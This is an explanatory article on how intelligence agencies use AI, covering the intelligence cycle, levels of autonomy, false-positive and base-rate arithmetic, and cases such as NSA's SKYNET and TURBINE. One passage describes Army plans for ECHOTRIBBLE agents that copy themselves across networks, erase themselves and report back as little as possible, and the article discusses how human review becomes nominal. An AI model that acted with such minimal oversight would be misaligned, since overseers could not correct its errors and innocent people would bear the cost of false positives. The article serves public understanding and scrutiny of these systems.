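# Autonomy and false positives in AI systems used by intelligence agencies

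## What do intelligence agencies use AI for, and what is a false positive?

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign states, armed groups, hackers and criminals, and turn it into reports and warnings for governments. They collect far more than their staff can read, so they use software to sort it. A growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI), which mostly means programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Some of these programs translate or summarise. Others produce alerts that a person, message or event may be a threat. A false positive is an alert about something that is not a threat. The damage it can do depends a good deal on the system's autonomy, meaning how much of the process from data to action the system completes without a person's decision.

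### The intelligence cycle

US agencies have organised their work around a model called the intelligence cycle for more than 80 years, as Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen note in *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The CIA's briefing *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps. *How the IC Works*, a public guide to the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community, adds a sixth, evaluation. AI plays some part in every step, but a much bigger one in the middle of the cycle than at the start.

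In the **direction** stage, political leaders and their advisers decide what they need to know, and software helps turn their priorities into instructions for satellites and other sensors. In *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) expected this second job to become automatic and nearly instantaneous. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) has also raised the possibility that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses AI to choose new surveillance targets.

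Agencies collect intelligence by meeting human sources, taking satellite pictures and intercepting signals. Machines start sorting intercepted signals almost at once. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) summarises how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did this in 2016. GCHQ chose which bearers (channels that carry communications) were likely to be worth tapping, and filters then discarded the traffic least likely to matter. Analysts ran queries over what was left. Some queries were about a single target and might use a selector, an identifier such as a phone number, while others combined several criteria. There were still too many results to open them all, so analysts used their judgement to choose. The British watchdog for these powers was confident that analysts never review most of the data that agencies collect in bulk.

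In **processing**, staff and machines decode messages, translate broadcasts and prepare images for analysts. AI is well suited to this work. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a model from the University of Missouri that searched satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. The volume of images also makes AI attractive. The head of the US agency for satellite imagery estimated that examining 20 years of its pictures by hand would take 8 million analysts.

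**Analysis.** Analysts weigh the processed material, fit it together and write down what they think it means. AI can point out connections between datasets, summarise documents and flag items for attention. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes a simple CIA system from some years ago that alerted analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. The alerts could not describe the developments, which were classified, so analysts had to come into the office to find out what had happened.

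In the **dissemination** stage, finished reports go to policymakers, whose questions start the cycle again. Blanchard and Taddeo also place the labelling of reports by urgency in this stage. AI can help draft and edit reports. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA has had software produce one report without human involvement.

In practice, the steps overlap, and analysts often send collectors back for more information. Some writers think AI makes the cycle obsolete. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* objects to treating AI as a way of running the same stages faster, and Grunspan and colleagues want collection, analysis and dissemination to happen at the same time. The cycle is still useful for thinking about errors because it shows which steps depend on which. If software mistranslates a phone call during processing,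 the analyst receives a wrong sentence that looks correct.

### Administration, cyber security and analysis

The study by Babuta and colleagues is still a good overview of the field. GCHQ commissioned it from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and the researchers interviewed people across Britain's national security agencies. They grouped the ways agencies could use AI, which were not necessarily ways they already did, into three categories: administrative automation, cyber security, and support for intelligence analysis.

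Administrative automation covers areas such as personnel, logistics and finance, and is mostly harmless. But Babuta and colleagues also include compliance in this category, including software that searches an agency's database logs for signs of improper use. This software can raise a false positive about one of the agency's own employees.

In cyber security, the main advantage of AI is that it can respond faster than any person could. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, so it misses new ones. An AI system can instead learn what normal activity on a network looks like, flag departures from it and respond in real time. The same method can look for insiders who may be leaking secrets, or check from mouse movements that the person at a keyboard is still the one who logged in. But unusual activity isn't necessarily hostile, so the system may also flag someone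 who is working through the night to meet a deadline.

Support for analysis is where most of the difficulty lies, and the RUSI researchers divided it further.

- *Language and image processing* includes transcription, translation, speaker identification, face matching and the summarising of video. These tools mostly turn material into a form that people can search. Their mistakes are wrong words and wrong faces, which may cause a false alert later on.
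- *Triage of bulk data* means filtering a large collection and flagging the items most worth a person's time. Babuta and colleagues thought AI would work best here as part of a back-and-forth with an analyst.
- *Behavioural analytics* uses data about individuals to draw conclusions about them or forecast what they will do. An agency might use it to look for insider threats, for people who could be persuaded to become sources, or for terrorists before they attack, though the RUSI team doubted that predictions about individuals would be of much value.

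The results of triage are easier to check than those of behavioural analytics. If a system flags a message as a discussion of explosives, an analyst can read the message. If it flags a man as likely to turn violent and he does nothing, the alert may have been false, or he may have changed his mind, or a visit from the police may have deterred him.

### What agencies say they are doing now

In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis was unusually open about the agency's use of AI. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Blanchard and Taddeo cite a 2019 figure of over 100 AI initiatives. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis software would help draft key judgments, check drafts against professional standards and flag trends for analysts to review. Semafor reported a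 two-year timetable for this. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and choose their own intermediate actions.

*CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, an article in The Decoder, relays a Politico report that the CIA had tested 300 AI projects in areas such as data processing and translation. The number is weak evidence of how much analysts depend on AI, because testing a tool doesn't mean they depend on it.

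One such tool is Osiris, a CIA system that applies a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to open-source material, meaning information that is public or for sale. Jennifer Ewbank, formerly the CIA's head of digital innovation, wrote in a paper for the Aspen Institute (2024) that it summarises large volumes of text and lets analysts ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. Bajak reported in 2024 that Osiris had thousands of users, and Collins (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use it.

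Agencies now use AI with secret material too. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, has ChatDIA, the first chatbot of its kind on the top-secret network that US agencies share. The DIA released it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, next wants to connect the agency's applications and build agents on its classified networks.

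The NSA wants AI to help it sort through the large volume of data it takes in every day, which includes intercepted communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. David Imbordino, who runs its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that AI could let the agency "triage so much more", and that analysts would soon evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks it can take now (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The NSA also planned a reorganisation from October 2026 that includes a new centre for AI (Collins, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that a human will always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*).

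Osiris and ChatDIA produce text, so their errors are harder to count than those of an alarm. Language models sometimes invent things. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that they are best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". A summary that wrongly names a company as part of a smuggling network has much the same effect as a false alert, even though these tools were not designed as detectors.

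### Scores, thresholds and errors

A typical detector gives each item a score, a number that is higher the more the item resembles the threats in the examples it learned from. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Suppose that a system screens 1,000 messages, scores each from 0 to 100, and has a threshold of 70. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

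| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real threat | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The 49 harmless messages that set off an alert are false positives. The 4 real threats that the system did not flag are false negatives. The remaining terms are proportions, and they are easy to mix up because each divides by a different total:

- The *base rate* is the share of the screened population that is a real threat before any screening: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
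- The *false-positive rate* is the share of all harmless cases that the system wrongly flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of alerts that are about real threats: 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

So a company selling this system could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 5%, while the analyst checking the alerts finds that three in four are wrong. Both figures are based on the same 49 messages. Anyone who reads that a system has "a low error rate" needs to know which figure the writer means. The missile-site model's 90% accuracy alone does not show how many of the places it marked had no missiles.

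Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 85 the system would raise fewer false alerts, but it would probably miss some of the 16 threats it caught before. At 50 it would miss fewer threats but flag many more harmless messages for the analyst. No setting is correct in itself, so people have to choose one based on how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongly suspected person, and on how many alerts the staff can review.

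The table is also a simplification, because it requires that someone knows the truth about all 1,000 messages and that "threat" has a clear meaning. A message from a known arms dealer about a birthday dinner could go in either row, depending on whether the agency is looking for dangerous messages or dangerous people.

A wrong alert is also different from a wrong decision. If an analyst opens one of the 49 messages, sees that it is a joke and closes it, the analyst has lost a minute and read a stranger's private joke. If the alert instead leads an agency to put the sender on a watchlist, the agency has made a decision, and the harm may be very large. In discussing reliability, Babuta and colleagues say that errors matter most when a system feeds a process that can end in direct action against an individual. An agency can also respond foolishly to a correct alert, or wrongly suspect someone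 with no help from a machine.

### What outsiders can know

Nobody outside the agencies can fill in a table like the one above for a real system. The 2026 statements about the CIA, the DIA and the NSA describe speed, volume and plans, but not error rates. Most are conference speeches by officials who want their agencies to look modern.

The figures that become public tend to be the favourable ones. In 2019 a contractor used AI to study the Chinese fentanyl trade for US agencies, and Bajak reports that it found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious commerce than human analysts had found alone. Officials were pleased and publicised the result. But a better detector could produce a longer list of suspects, and so could a worse one with a low threshold. Telling which was the case would require knowing how many people on the list had done nothing wrong.

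Outsiders know little about how intelligence agencies use AI. MuckRock's *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis* shows that when a member of the public requested such records, the agency would neither confirm nor deny having any. The ACLU listed a few of the NSA's uses, including gathering information on foreign governments, language processing, searching networks for cyber threats and monitoring the agency's own analysts, and said that this was about all outsiders knew. Babuta and colleagues had better access, through confidential interviews, but omitted or sanitised some material in consultation with their project partners. Blanchard and Taddeo had to work from public sources, most of them about the United States, so even less is known about agencies in other countries.

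Even apart from secrecy, an agency may not know its own error rates. Analysts can count the alerts they investigate and dismiss. To estimate false negatives, someone would have to review a sample of the messages the system passed over, which is the work the agency bought the system to avoid.

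## How much can these systems do without a person?

The same system can be very autonomous in one part of its work and hardly autonomous in another. An analyst may read every alert and a senior officer may sign every decision, but if nobody looks at the messages the system doesn't flag, the system alone decides what happens to them. An agency that builds or buys such a system therefore makes several separate choices about autonomy, though officials tend to talk about them as one.

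### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and engineers can choose the level for each stage separately.

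The levels are based on an older ten-point scale by Sheridan and William Verplank, which is easiest to picture at the decision stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 up it acts first, and the person may or may not hear about it afterwards. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving people at all.

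More automation doesn't always mean less human control, though a ladder like this can give that impression. An analyst who can search a million call records in a second has more control over an investigation than one who has to leaf through them. But Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. An analyst who used to read messages may now spend the day checking a machine's analysis of them, which takes a different skill.

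Intelligence agencies do most of their own work in the first two stages. *AI and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote for the CIA's journal under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign missile site themselves, so they have an intelligence service watch it and do much of the interpreting. Others, such as ministers, police forces or armies, often make the decisions and act on them. An agency could therefore automate all its own work and still truthfully say that humans make the decisions.

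### A flagged phone number

Suppose police seize a bomb maker's phone and find that one number called it five times in a week. An intelligence agency wants to know whether the owner of that number is a threat. The table shows the two extremes of how it could find out at each stage.

| Stage | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An analyst requests the call records of this one number. | Software collects the records of every number in contact with the bomb-maker, and then of all their contacts. |
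| Analysing it | The analyst looks up the owner and reads the records. | Software scores each number by its pattern of calls and labels this one a probable accomplice. |
| Selecting a decision | The analyst weighs up whether to drop the number, monitor it or put its owner on a watchlist. | Software selects the watchlist. |
| Carrying it out | An officer writes the watchlist entry and submits it. | Software creates the entry and sends it to every border post. |

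The phone number belongs to a taxi dispatcher who was calling to say that the car was outside. In the low-autonomy version, the analyst probably discovers this at the second stage and drops the matter. In the high-autonomy version, the mistake goes unnoticed until the dispatcher is stopped at an airport.

Agencies can divide the work between software and people. If software does the collecting and scoring and people do the rest, the dispatcher has a fair chance of being cleared, provided that the analyst looks at more than the score. But an analyst can also wrongly conclude that the number is hostile, and software can then send that error to every border post within seconds.

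High autonomy at the first stage also intrudes on the privacy of uninvolved people. If each number has 50 contacts, two rounds of automatic collection bring in up to 2,550 numbers, nearly all belonging to people who have nothing to do with bombs. The agency holds their call records even if no alert ever names them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials seldom talk about stages. They usually say where the human is in relation to a "loop".

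With a human *in the loop*, the system doesn't act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time, though someone may read the log afterwards.

In the taxi dispatcher's case, an in-the-loop system would submit the watchlist entry only after an officer clicked "approve". An on-the-loop system might submit it after thirty minutes unless the officer cancelled. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but if the officer is at lunch and doesn't respond, only the on-the-loop system would put the dispatcher on the list.

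Each of these labels describes a single step, so "there is a human in the loop" means little unless the reader knows which step it refers to. Government Executive, a news outlet that ran a longer version of the Defense One article on the CIA's AI co-workers, reports that humans will still be "looped into the process" when the co-workers arrive. That could mean that an analyst must approve every sentence, or that an analyst receives the finished product and may change it.

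### Tools that choose what analysts look at

The least autonomous systems that agencies have described in public rank or select material for an analyst. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, runs many of its images through computer vision first. Rear Adm. Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that the software helps analysts know which images to look at, and that the analysts work out what the images mean (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*).

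The system has a lot of autonomy in selecting information, some in analysing it, and none that Baker mentioned in deciding or acting. When it produces a false positive, an analyst spends some time looking at a picture of an ordinary warehouse.

The agency then uses the analysts' observations to improve its AI systems. This should help the software stop flagging warehouses. It will help much less with false negatives if the analysts mostly look at images the software has picked, because they will have few observations about the rest.

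### Products that no person made

The NGA also circulates some products that no person has worked on. In June 2025 its director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said these now carry the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth believed the NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely, and said readers as senior as the president needed to know when a product was made entirely by machine.

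The label includes a matrix that shows which part of the work the machine did. It separates the "exploitation" of an image, which means working out what the image contains, from the dissemination of the result. In the four-stage model, automating exploitation is automating analysis, and automating dissemination is automating an action. A reader has much less reason to worry if an analyst interpreted the image and software sent the product out than if software did both.

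The agency has not released the label's full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it indicates how often the machine is wrong. Whitworth did not want this much autonomy everywhere, and said a human may need to double-check the model for targeting, warnings of attack and the safety of navigation.

The autonomy of the CIA's AI-generated report, which Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced in April 2026, is harder to judge because press accounts differ. Semafor described the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder, relaying Politico, described it as fully autonomous. Defense One reported only that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. That weaker claim would also fit a report written with a person's involvement, which is how many people now use AI.

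None of the three accounts states the report's subject or sources, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. One officer may have typed in a question and another may have read the answer before releasing it. In that case, software did all the analysis, but people controlled the input and output. If instead the software picked the topic, gathered the material and sent the result to policymakers, the CIA has taken a far bigger step. Semafor said only that the report may be the first of its kind. The NGA had been sending out machine-made products for at least ten months by then, though they may have contained little prose.

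The planned AI co-workers will have less formal autonomy than whatever wrote that report, since they are supposed to assist analysts who remain in charge. They will help to draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but reaching those conclusions is a large part of the thinking. Analysts can reject a draft, but reading it first makes it harder to form an independent view, and harder still if the software that checks the draft overlooks the same things as the software that wrote it.

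Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade. Grunspan and colleagues, one a retired CIA officer and two still working on the agency's digital strategy, sketch how that might come about, in an article that gives their own views and assumes large advances in AI. They foresee three phases:

1. AI automates repetitive tasks, and officers check its output.
2. AI becomes a collaborator. It combines sources and fills gaps in the data, while officers guide the hypotheses.
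3. AI monitors world events and helps to plan influence operations, and officers concentrate on oversight, strategy and final decisions.

The article leaves final decisions to people, but in the third phase it describes, AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries. If the software exploits an opportunity by itself, no person has made a final decision about that opportunity. These two claims are consistent only if a "final decision" can be a general one, made in advance, about which kinds of opportunity the software may exploit.

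### Hacking tools

Agencies have already automated some of their hacking in roughly this way. In 2014 The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware* described classified files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about TURBINE, a system that controlled implants. Implants are malicious software that the NSA secretly installs on other people's computers and network equipment.

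Computerworld cites earlier reports that the NSA had installed more than 50,000 implants and expected to reach 85,000 by the end of 2013. Operators could not manage that many individually. A top-secret 2009 presentation proposed that TURBINE should control implants in groups, so that the network could grow into the millions. According to Boing Boing (2014), a component called the "Expert System" would work "like the brain" and select the best tools for extracting data from each infected machine. Sensors elsewhere in the network could alert TURBINE when a target was communicating, which allowed it to start an attack.

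TURBINE therefore had high autonomy at the last two stages, where the NGA's image tools have little or none. Yet it was not very intelligent, since the NSA used a pre-programmed expert system, an old kind of AI that follows rules people have written. Autonomy depends on how much an agency lets a system do, so even a simple program can have a great deal of it if someone connects it to enough computers.

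Controlling implants in groups also means that one mistake can affect many people. An operator who writes a bad rule for a group of 1,000 computers may hack 1,000 innocent people before anyone notices. Whether this happened, and how often, is unknown. The presentation is good evidence of what the NSA wanted from TURBINE, but weaker evidence of how much the system did unattended.

The US Army now wants a system with more freedom than TURBINE, although the Army is planning for military attacks and TURBINE was mainly a tool for spying. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents Biddle obtained about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to build AI agents that find their own way through an adversary's network and "neutralize" targets there. The Army defines this as disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

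Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes planned agents whose operators can set initial triggers that determine what and where to attack. In a scenario the Army showed to vendors, an agent arrives on a laptop, finds other possible targets on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Once the agents have finished, they erase themselves. According to the project's web page, they must work "with minimal human oversight".

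They should also report back as little as possible, to avoid discovery. That requirement nearly rules out a human on the loop as well as in the loop, because an officer who receives almost no messages from an agent has little to watch and few chances to intervene. Experts told Biddle that agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on their way to a target. If an agent mistook the utility's computers for the target, the attack would follow the false positive almost immediately.

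Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool. Army Cyber Command is much more cautious in describing its existing agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all of their work had a human in the loop for now. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank compares each agent to a new human operator who may do only basic things, and says that so far none has strayed. In August, DefenseScoop quoted him as saying that humans were still responsible for all risk.

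Eubank was talking about agents already in use, while the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe one that the Army would like to have, so both accounts can be true. The command does intend to loosen its controls. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes agents gradually gaining autonomy as they prove themselves. In an earlier plan, described in *Forging the Future*, the U.S. Army expected semi-autonomous agents by 2033. In August, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that a newer project called Griffin will build agents that respond to intruders alongside a human operator, or in future "perhaps" without one (DefenseScoop). Any description of how autonomous these systems are may be out of date within months.

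### Formal and practical autonomy

Everything so far has been about *formal autonomy*, meaning what a system's design and the agency's rules let it do without a person's approval. This can differ greatly from *practical autonomy*, which is how much of the outcome the system actually determines.

This can happen when people always take the system's advice. If the software in the phone example could only recommend watchlisting, and an officer had to approve each entry, it would be at level 5 of the ten-point scale on paper. But if the officer approved every recommendation without looking into it, the dispatcher would end up on the list just as surely as at level 10. There are good reasons to fear this, including experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article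 in the CIA's journal, warns that machine-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

Workload can have the same effect on even a perfectly sceptical reviewer. Ceder reports Eubank saying that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent produces about three months' worth of human work every day. Eubank's staff check in with their agents daily, but nobody can review three months of work in a day, so they must be checking samples, summaries, or only the parts that look odd.

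A system can also decide cases without a person when nobody sees what it discarded. Suppose that software screens 10,000 phone numbers and shows an analyst the 50 with the highest scores. The analyst studies them carefully, rejects 30 and passes on 20. In practice, the software has decided the other 9,950 cases, although formally it has decided none.

If the analyst never has time to scroll down to the other 9,950, it makes little difference whether the software deletes them or ranks them lower. GCHQ's filters for bulk data worked on a similar principle. The NSA has promised that a human will always check what its models produce, but even if the agency keeps its word, the promise doesn't cover what the models leave out.

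This kind of autonomy mainly produces false negatives, but it can also make false positives worse. Suppose the software shows the analyst the dispatcher's five calls to the bomb-maker but leaves out the 200 calls to other customers that week. All five calls are real, but a careful analyst could study them and still reach the wrong conclusion.

A person still chose the threshold, wrote the rule for the group of implants or set the trigger for the attack, and that person can be held responsible. A well-chosen rule may also treat people more consistently than a hundred tired analysts would. But the person who sets a threshold makes one decision about 10,000 numbers without ever hearing of the taxi dispatcher, and nobody at that point knows the fact that would clear the dispatcher's name.

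Systems can also be less autonomous in practice than they are formally. A machine-made NGA product may reach a commander without human involvement, but the commander may then ask an analyst to look at the image before acting. Labeling the product as machine-made makes this more likely, which is the best argument for the label.

An agency could assess how autonomous its systems are in practice by recording how often reviewers overrule the software and how long they take, and by having someone read a random sample of what the software discarded. A very low rate of overruling would not prove much alone, because the software might be right. Review times would be more informative. An officer who approves 400 alerts in an hour has spent an average of nine seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to evaluate it.

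## Why can an accurate detector flag mostly innocent people?

Real threats are rare, and it is hard to detect them without also flagging many innocent people who resemble them. Suppose a city of a million people contains ten terrorists, and a detector catches all ten while wrongly flagging only one harmless person in a thousand. It classifies 99.9% of the city correctly, but it also flags about 1,000 innocent people, so about 99% of its alerts are false. This can happen even if nobody made a mistake in building the detector.

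### Calculating precision

Precision depends on the base rate, the false-positive rate and the *detection rate*, which is the share of real threats that the system flags (engineers call it recall). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them like this:

> precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

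The numerator is the share of all cases that are real threats and set off an alert. The denominator is the share of all cases that set off an alert, rightly or wrongly.

The system in the first section had a detection rate of 80% (16 of 20 threats), a false-positive rate of 5% and a base rate of 2%. The numerator is therefore 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The harmless messages add 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 to the denominator, and 0.016 / 0.065 is about 25%. If the same system screens messages with a different base rate, its precision changes enormously:

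| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |

A company needs many examples of threats to test its product, so it might well use a collection in which half the messages are threats. It could truthfully report that 94% of the alerts were correct. If an agency then used the product on ordinary traffic, where one message in 10,000 is a threat, about one alert in 626 would be correct.

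The formula is easier to do in your head with odds. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds that any message is a threat, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 80 / 5 = 16. The messages include 1 threat for every 49 harmless ones, so the alerts contain 16 threats for every 49 harmless messages, as in the original table. For at least half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate must therefore be no higher than roughly the detection rate times the base rate. If one message in 10,000 is a threat, that limit is about 0.008%.

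An agency can improve the odds in two ways without a better detector. It can screen a smaller group in which threats are more common, such as people who have been in touch with a known bomb-maker. Or it can run a second test on whatever the first one flags. If the second test is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, it multiplies the odds by 16 again, so the flagged messages go from 16 threats per 49 harmless ones to 256 per 49, a precision of 84%. However, only 64% of threats are flagged by both tests. The tests' mistakes are also often related. A second program that reads the same call records may flag the same taxi dispatcher for the same reason.

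### Choosing the threshold

Every threshold is a compromise between false alerts and misses. If someone can put a cost on each kind of error, there is a rule for finding the best one. The system should raise an alert whenever

> probability of a threat > cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

If missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a false alert, the cut-off is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. An agency following this rule would be willing to open 100 harmless messages to find one more real threat, so low precision doesn't prove that the agency chose a bad cut-off.

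The probability of a threat depends on the base rate as well as the score. To get a threshold for the score itself, the rule becomes

> (frequency of the score among threats) / (frequency of the score among harmless cases) > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 2% and the same costs, the right-hand side is 49 / 100, or about 0.5, so the system should flag even some messages whose scores are more common among harmless messages than among threats. With a base rate of one in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 100, so the system should flag only messages whose scores are at least 100 times as common among threats as among harmless messages. As threats become rarer, the threshold has to rise, and the system will miss a larger share of them.

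The harm done by a false alert also depends on what the agency does next, so different uses need different thresholds. If an analyst will only open a message, a 1% chance of a threat may be enough. If the alert puts somebody on a watchlist, the agency might consider a miss only twice as bad as a false alert, and it should then require a probability of at least one in three.

In practice, agencies may struggle to say how much harm each kind of error does. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US defence department, gives the example of a missile warning system. A false alarm disrupts the normal work of a base, while a missed attack kills people and destroys equipment. These losses aren't in the same units, and Ish and colleagues doubt that anyone can simply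 add them together.

They avoid this problem by asking how much time analysts have and how many useful items they will find in that time. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold makes the system flag exactly as many items as the analysts can review. If it flags more, the analysts work through a list with a smaller share of useful items than a stricter threshold would have given them. If it flags fewer, they spend the rest of the day on items the system has rejected. The best threshold therefore changes when an agency hires or loses staff, even if the software and the threats stay the same.

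### Why accuracy can be the wrong measure

Ish and colleagues also show that the more accurate of two systems can be the less useful one. In their invented example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day and has time for 100. Only ten of the 10,000 contain anything useful. Choosing at random, the analyst would find one useful image every ten days. Here is what happens with the help of two different systems:

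| Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Useful images found per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 62% | 2% | 3 |
| 99% | 10% | 1% | 1 |

The 99% system gets more images right because nearly all the images are useless and it is better at rejecting those. A program that rejected every image would be even more accurate, at 99.9%, but the analyst would find nothing with it.

Even the better system is wrong about 97 of the 100 images the analyst opens, yet it has made the analyst 30 times as productive. Alternatively, the analyst could look at ten images every three days instead of 100 every day and find as much as before. This is the best case for a detector with low precision, because checking an alert takes little effort and the alternative is to search almost blindly.

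The argument works because the system only selects what an analyst looks at, a function that Ish and colleagues call information prioritisation. They distinguish it from three others: directing the collection of new intelligence, analysing data without supervision, and evaluating the agency's own work. In collection, a false positive may send a drone to the wrong valley or give a case officer a useless lead. In unsupervised analysis, it may leave a policymaker with a false belief, and Ish and colleagues found no simple way to measure the damage. An agency should therefore decide how it will use the system's output before choosing which error rate matters.

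The RAND model also counts a false positive only as wasted time. That is reasonable for pictures of empty fields, but it leaves out the intrusion on privacy when the system flags a person.

### The SKYNET experiment

The best public example of a detector that screened a whole population comes from Pakistan. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone metadata, which records when and where people used their phones but not what they said. The researchers had "a handful" of known couriers' selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) and wanted to find others with similar patterns of use.

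They searched about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They chose not to trace calls outwards from known suspects. Searching this way could in principle reveal a courier who had never phoned another suspect, but it meant searching a population in which almost everyone was harmless.

For each selector, the software measured 80 features of how its owner called and travelled. One was the number of different phone masts the selector had used, since couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The first detector took the average of the known couriers' features and looked for selectors close to it. When the researchers set the threshold so that the detector missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else.

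The researchers then tried a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of masts. To test the method, they trained the software on six of seven known courier selectors and many ordinary selectors, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. They compared the results with 100,000 random selectors, which they assumed were all harmless.

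The random forest had a false-positive rate (the NSA calls it the "false-alarm rate") of only 0.18%, but it still missed half the couriers. The researchers then searched a database of intelligence reports for more training examples. They took mobile numbers from one office's reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

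The researchers also ran the software on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the 500 with the highest scores were "tasked", meaning the agency had already chosen them for surveillance.

| Method | False-alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Tasked selectors in top 500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 |
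| Random forest, with extra examples | 0.008% | 21 |

### From 0.008% to thousands of people

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million selectors means 99,000 false alerts. At 0.008% there would still be 4,400.

The slides don't give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the precision is unknown. If there were 1,000, or one in every 55,000 selectors, the software would catch 500 of them. Its precision would be about 0.5% with 99,000 false alerts and about 10% with 4,400. If there were only 100 couriers, even the better version would have a precision of about 1%. A very low false-positive rate can still produce a list on which 90% or even 99% of the people are not couriers.

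These totals assume that the NSA would have flagged everyone who scored above the threshold from the test. The researchers instead looked at the top 500 scores, which is in effect a much higher threshold. A list of 500 can't contain more than 500 false positives, but it would probably also miss more couriers.

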